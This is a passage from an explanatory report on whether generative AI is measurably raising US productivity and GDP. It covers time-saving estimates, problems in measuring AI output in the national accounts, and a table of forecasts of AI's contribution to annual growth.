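AI could be raising productivity by too little to detect in these figures. In the earlier illustration, employees who use AI every day save 2 percent of all working hours. If that saving built up over three years and they used all of it to produce more, AI would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, enough to account for most of the pickup since 2019. If they used only a quarter of it to produce more, AI would have added less than 0.2 points a year, which a routine data revision could hide.

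The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people put all the time they save to productive use. Someone who saves time writing a report can spend it improving the report, which may not increase sales, or taking a longer break.

Anthropic's estimates from Claude usage, 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, also start from time saved. Only the lower figures are adjusted for tasks that Claude fails or for bottlenecks. For illustration, if a third of the tasks failed and saved no time, a gain of 1.8 points would shrink to 1.2. If tasks that AI had not sped up then reduced the remaining gain by 40 percent, it would fall to about 0.7.

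Adding the estimated 0.7 percentage points to the 1.5 percent growth of 2007 to 2019 gives 2.2 percent, close to the current rate. The estimate describes a decade of widespread AI use, not AI's effect in 2026, so the match is not evidence for it.

### What GDP can miss

GDP counts what people pay, so it can miss part of what AI is worth to them. Someone who gets help with a tax form from a free chatbot adds nothing directly to GDP, and if they used to pay an accountant, GDP falls. Statisticians also have to adjust for quality, which is hard for a product that changes every few months. If an AI service costs the same as last year but does twice as much, they should record a 50 percent fall in its price and a doubling of its quantity. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI.

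*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tries to measure how much the official method leaves out. Anton Korinek, who has since joined Anthropic, is one of its authors. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the paper values the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025 and measures its growth in three ways:

- Spending on computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or by about 140 percent a year.
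- Computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year, because newer chips do more for the same money.
- Quality-adjusted output, which also counts better algorithms, grew by 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025.

The paper describes AI revenue growth as moderate, but it is moderate only compared with the third measure. Few industries of any size have more than doubled their spending two years in a row.

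Growth of 2,271 percent means that output rose nearly 24-fold, doubling every 80 days, which is even faster than METR's task horizon doubles. Computing capacity tripled, and a roughly eightfold improvement in efficiency accounts for the rest. The paper estimates efficiency from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test and from assumptions about the cost of training.

This is the weakest step. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models only three times as efficient each year. With that figure, quality-adjusted output would grow by 800 percent. Measuring price at a fixed test score also overstates what customers gain, because the price of matching last year's model falls much faster than the price of the newest one, which many of them want.

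How much would GDP growth change if statisticians accepted the 24-fold figure? For a small sector,

points added to GDP growth = sector's share of GDP × sector's growth rate

where growth is a continuous rate, so that a doubling counts as 69 percent and a 24-fold rise as 317 percent. The AI sector's $250 billion is about 0.8 percent of US GDP.

| Sector's share of GDP | Sector's growth in a year | Points added to GDP growth |
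|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Doubles | 0.6 |
| 0.8% | 24-fold | 2.5 |
| 8% | Doubles | 5.5 |

A sector ten times as large that only doubled would add more than twice as much. Still, 2.5 points would double the US economy's growth rate, so the small share alone does not make the measurement problem trivial.

The true omission is probably much smaller. GDP already includes the growth in spending on AI. Most importantly, firms buy much of AI's output to make other things, and GDP does not count such inputs separately. If statisticians recorded more AI output, they would also have to record more inputs for the firms buying it, and the two corrections would cancel. Only AI output that goes to households, exports or investment would raise GDP. If that were a fifth of the total, the 2.5 points would become 0.5.

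Output figures capture most of AI's effects on the rest of the economy even if statisticians mismeasure the value of AI itself. If a warehouse uses AI to ship twice as many parcels with the same staff, the extra parcels count towards measured output. Gains are harder to see in government services, where statisticians often measure output by what it costs to provide, and in quality improvements that nobody charges for.

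Jack Clark of Anthropic, who writes Import AI, cannot reconcile what AI can do with an economy that stays normal. Part of the explanation is that AI output is an input, so the value of a 24-fold increase depends on how much more firms and households can do with it. The price they pay for each unit is also falling almost as fast as the quantity rises.

### Forecasts against the figures

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. The median is about 0.7 percentage points, and only four are above 1.5.

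The forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and cost savings to Europe. Researchers writing for the European Central Bank (ECB) also used his framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US research group, used his assumption that automation pays in 23 percent of exposed tasks. At the higher end, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed AI's effect on productivity rather than estimating it. It used 1.5 points a year, based on Goldman Sachs and on a paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then calculated the effect on GDP. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, built its own model, which allows for slow sectors becoming a larger part of the economy.

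| Forecast | What it covers | Extra points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| IMF | European productivity | 0.2 |
| ECB | Euro area TFP | 0.3 |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity in countries such as the US and UK | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | 0.7–1.3 |
| Anthropic | US productivity, from Claude usage | 0.7–1.8 |
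| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity after wide adoption | 1.5 |
| BIS | GDP | 2.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Productivity, including faster innovation | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | Output, if AI can do all work within 20 years | about 16 |
| GATE | World output by 2035 | about 27 |

The last two figures are additions to normal growth, so they are lower than the 18 and 30 in Cunningham's list, which are total growth rates. They also come from scenarios. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

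Newer evidence has not resolved the disagreement among experts. In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, they still disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Output figures cannot settle that question before such AI is widely used.

The current figures are compatible with nearly every forecast in the table. Productivity is growing 0.9 points faster than it did from 2007 to 2019, and AI could be contributing anywhere from nothing to about 0.9 points, or more if other sources of growth have weakened. Most of the forecasts are also for later years. Penn Wharton, for example, expects AI's contribution to peak at 0.2 points in 2032.

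It could take decades to confirm one of the smaller forecasts from productivity figures alone. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. Economists would need 36 years of data for a half-point rise to be twice its standard error, and many other things would have changed by then. A two-point rise would take a little over two years to detect, and a ten-point rise would be obvious within one.
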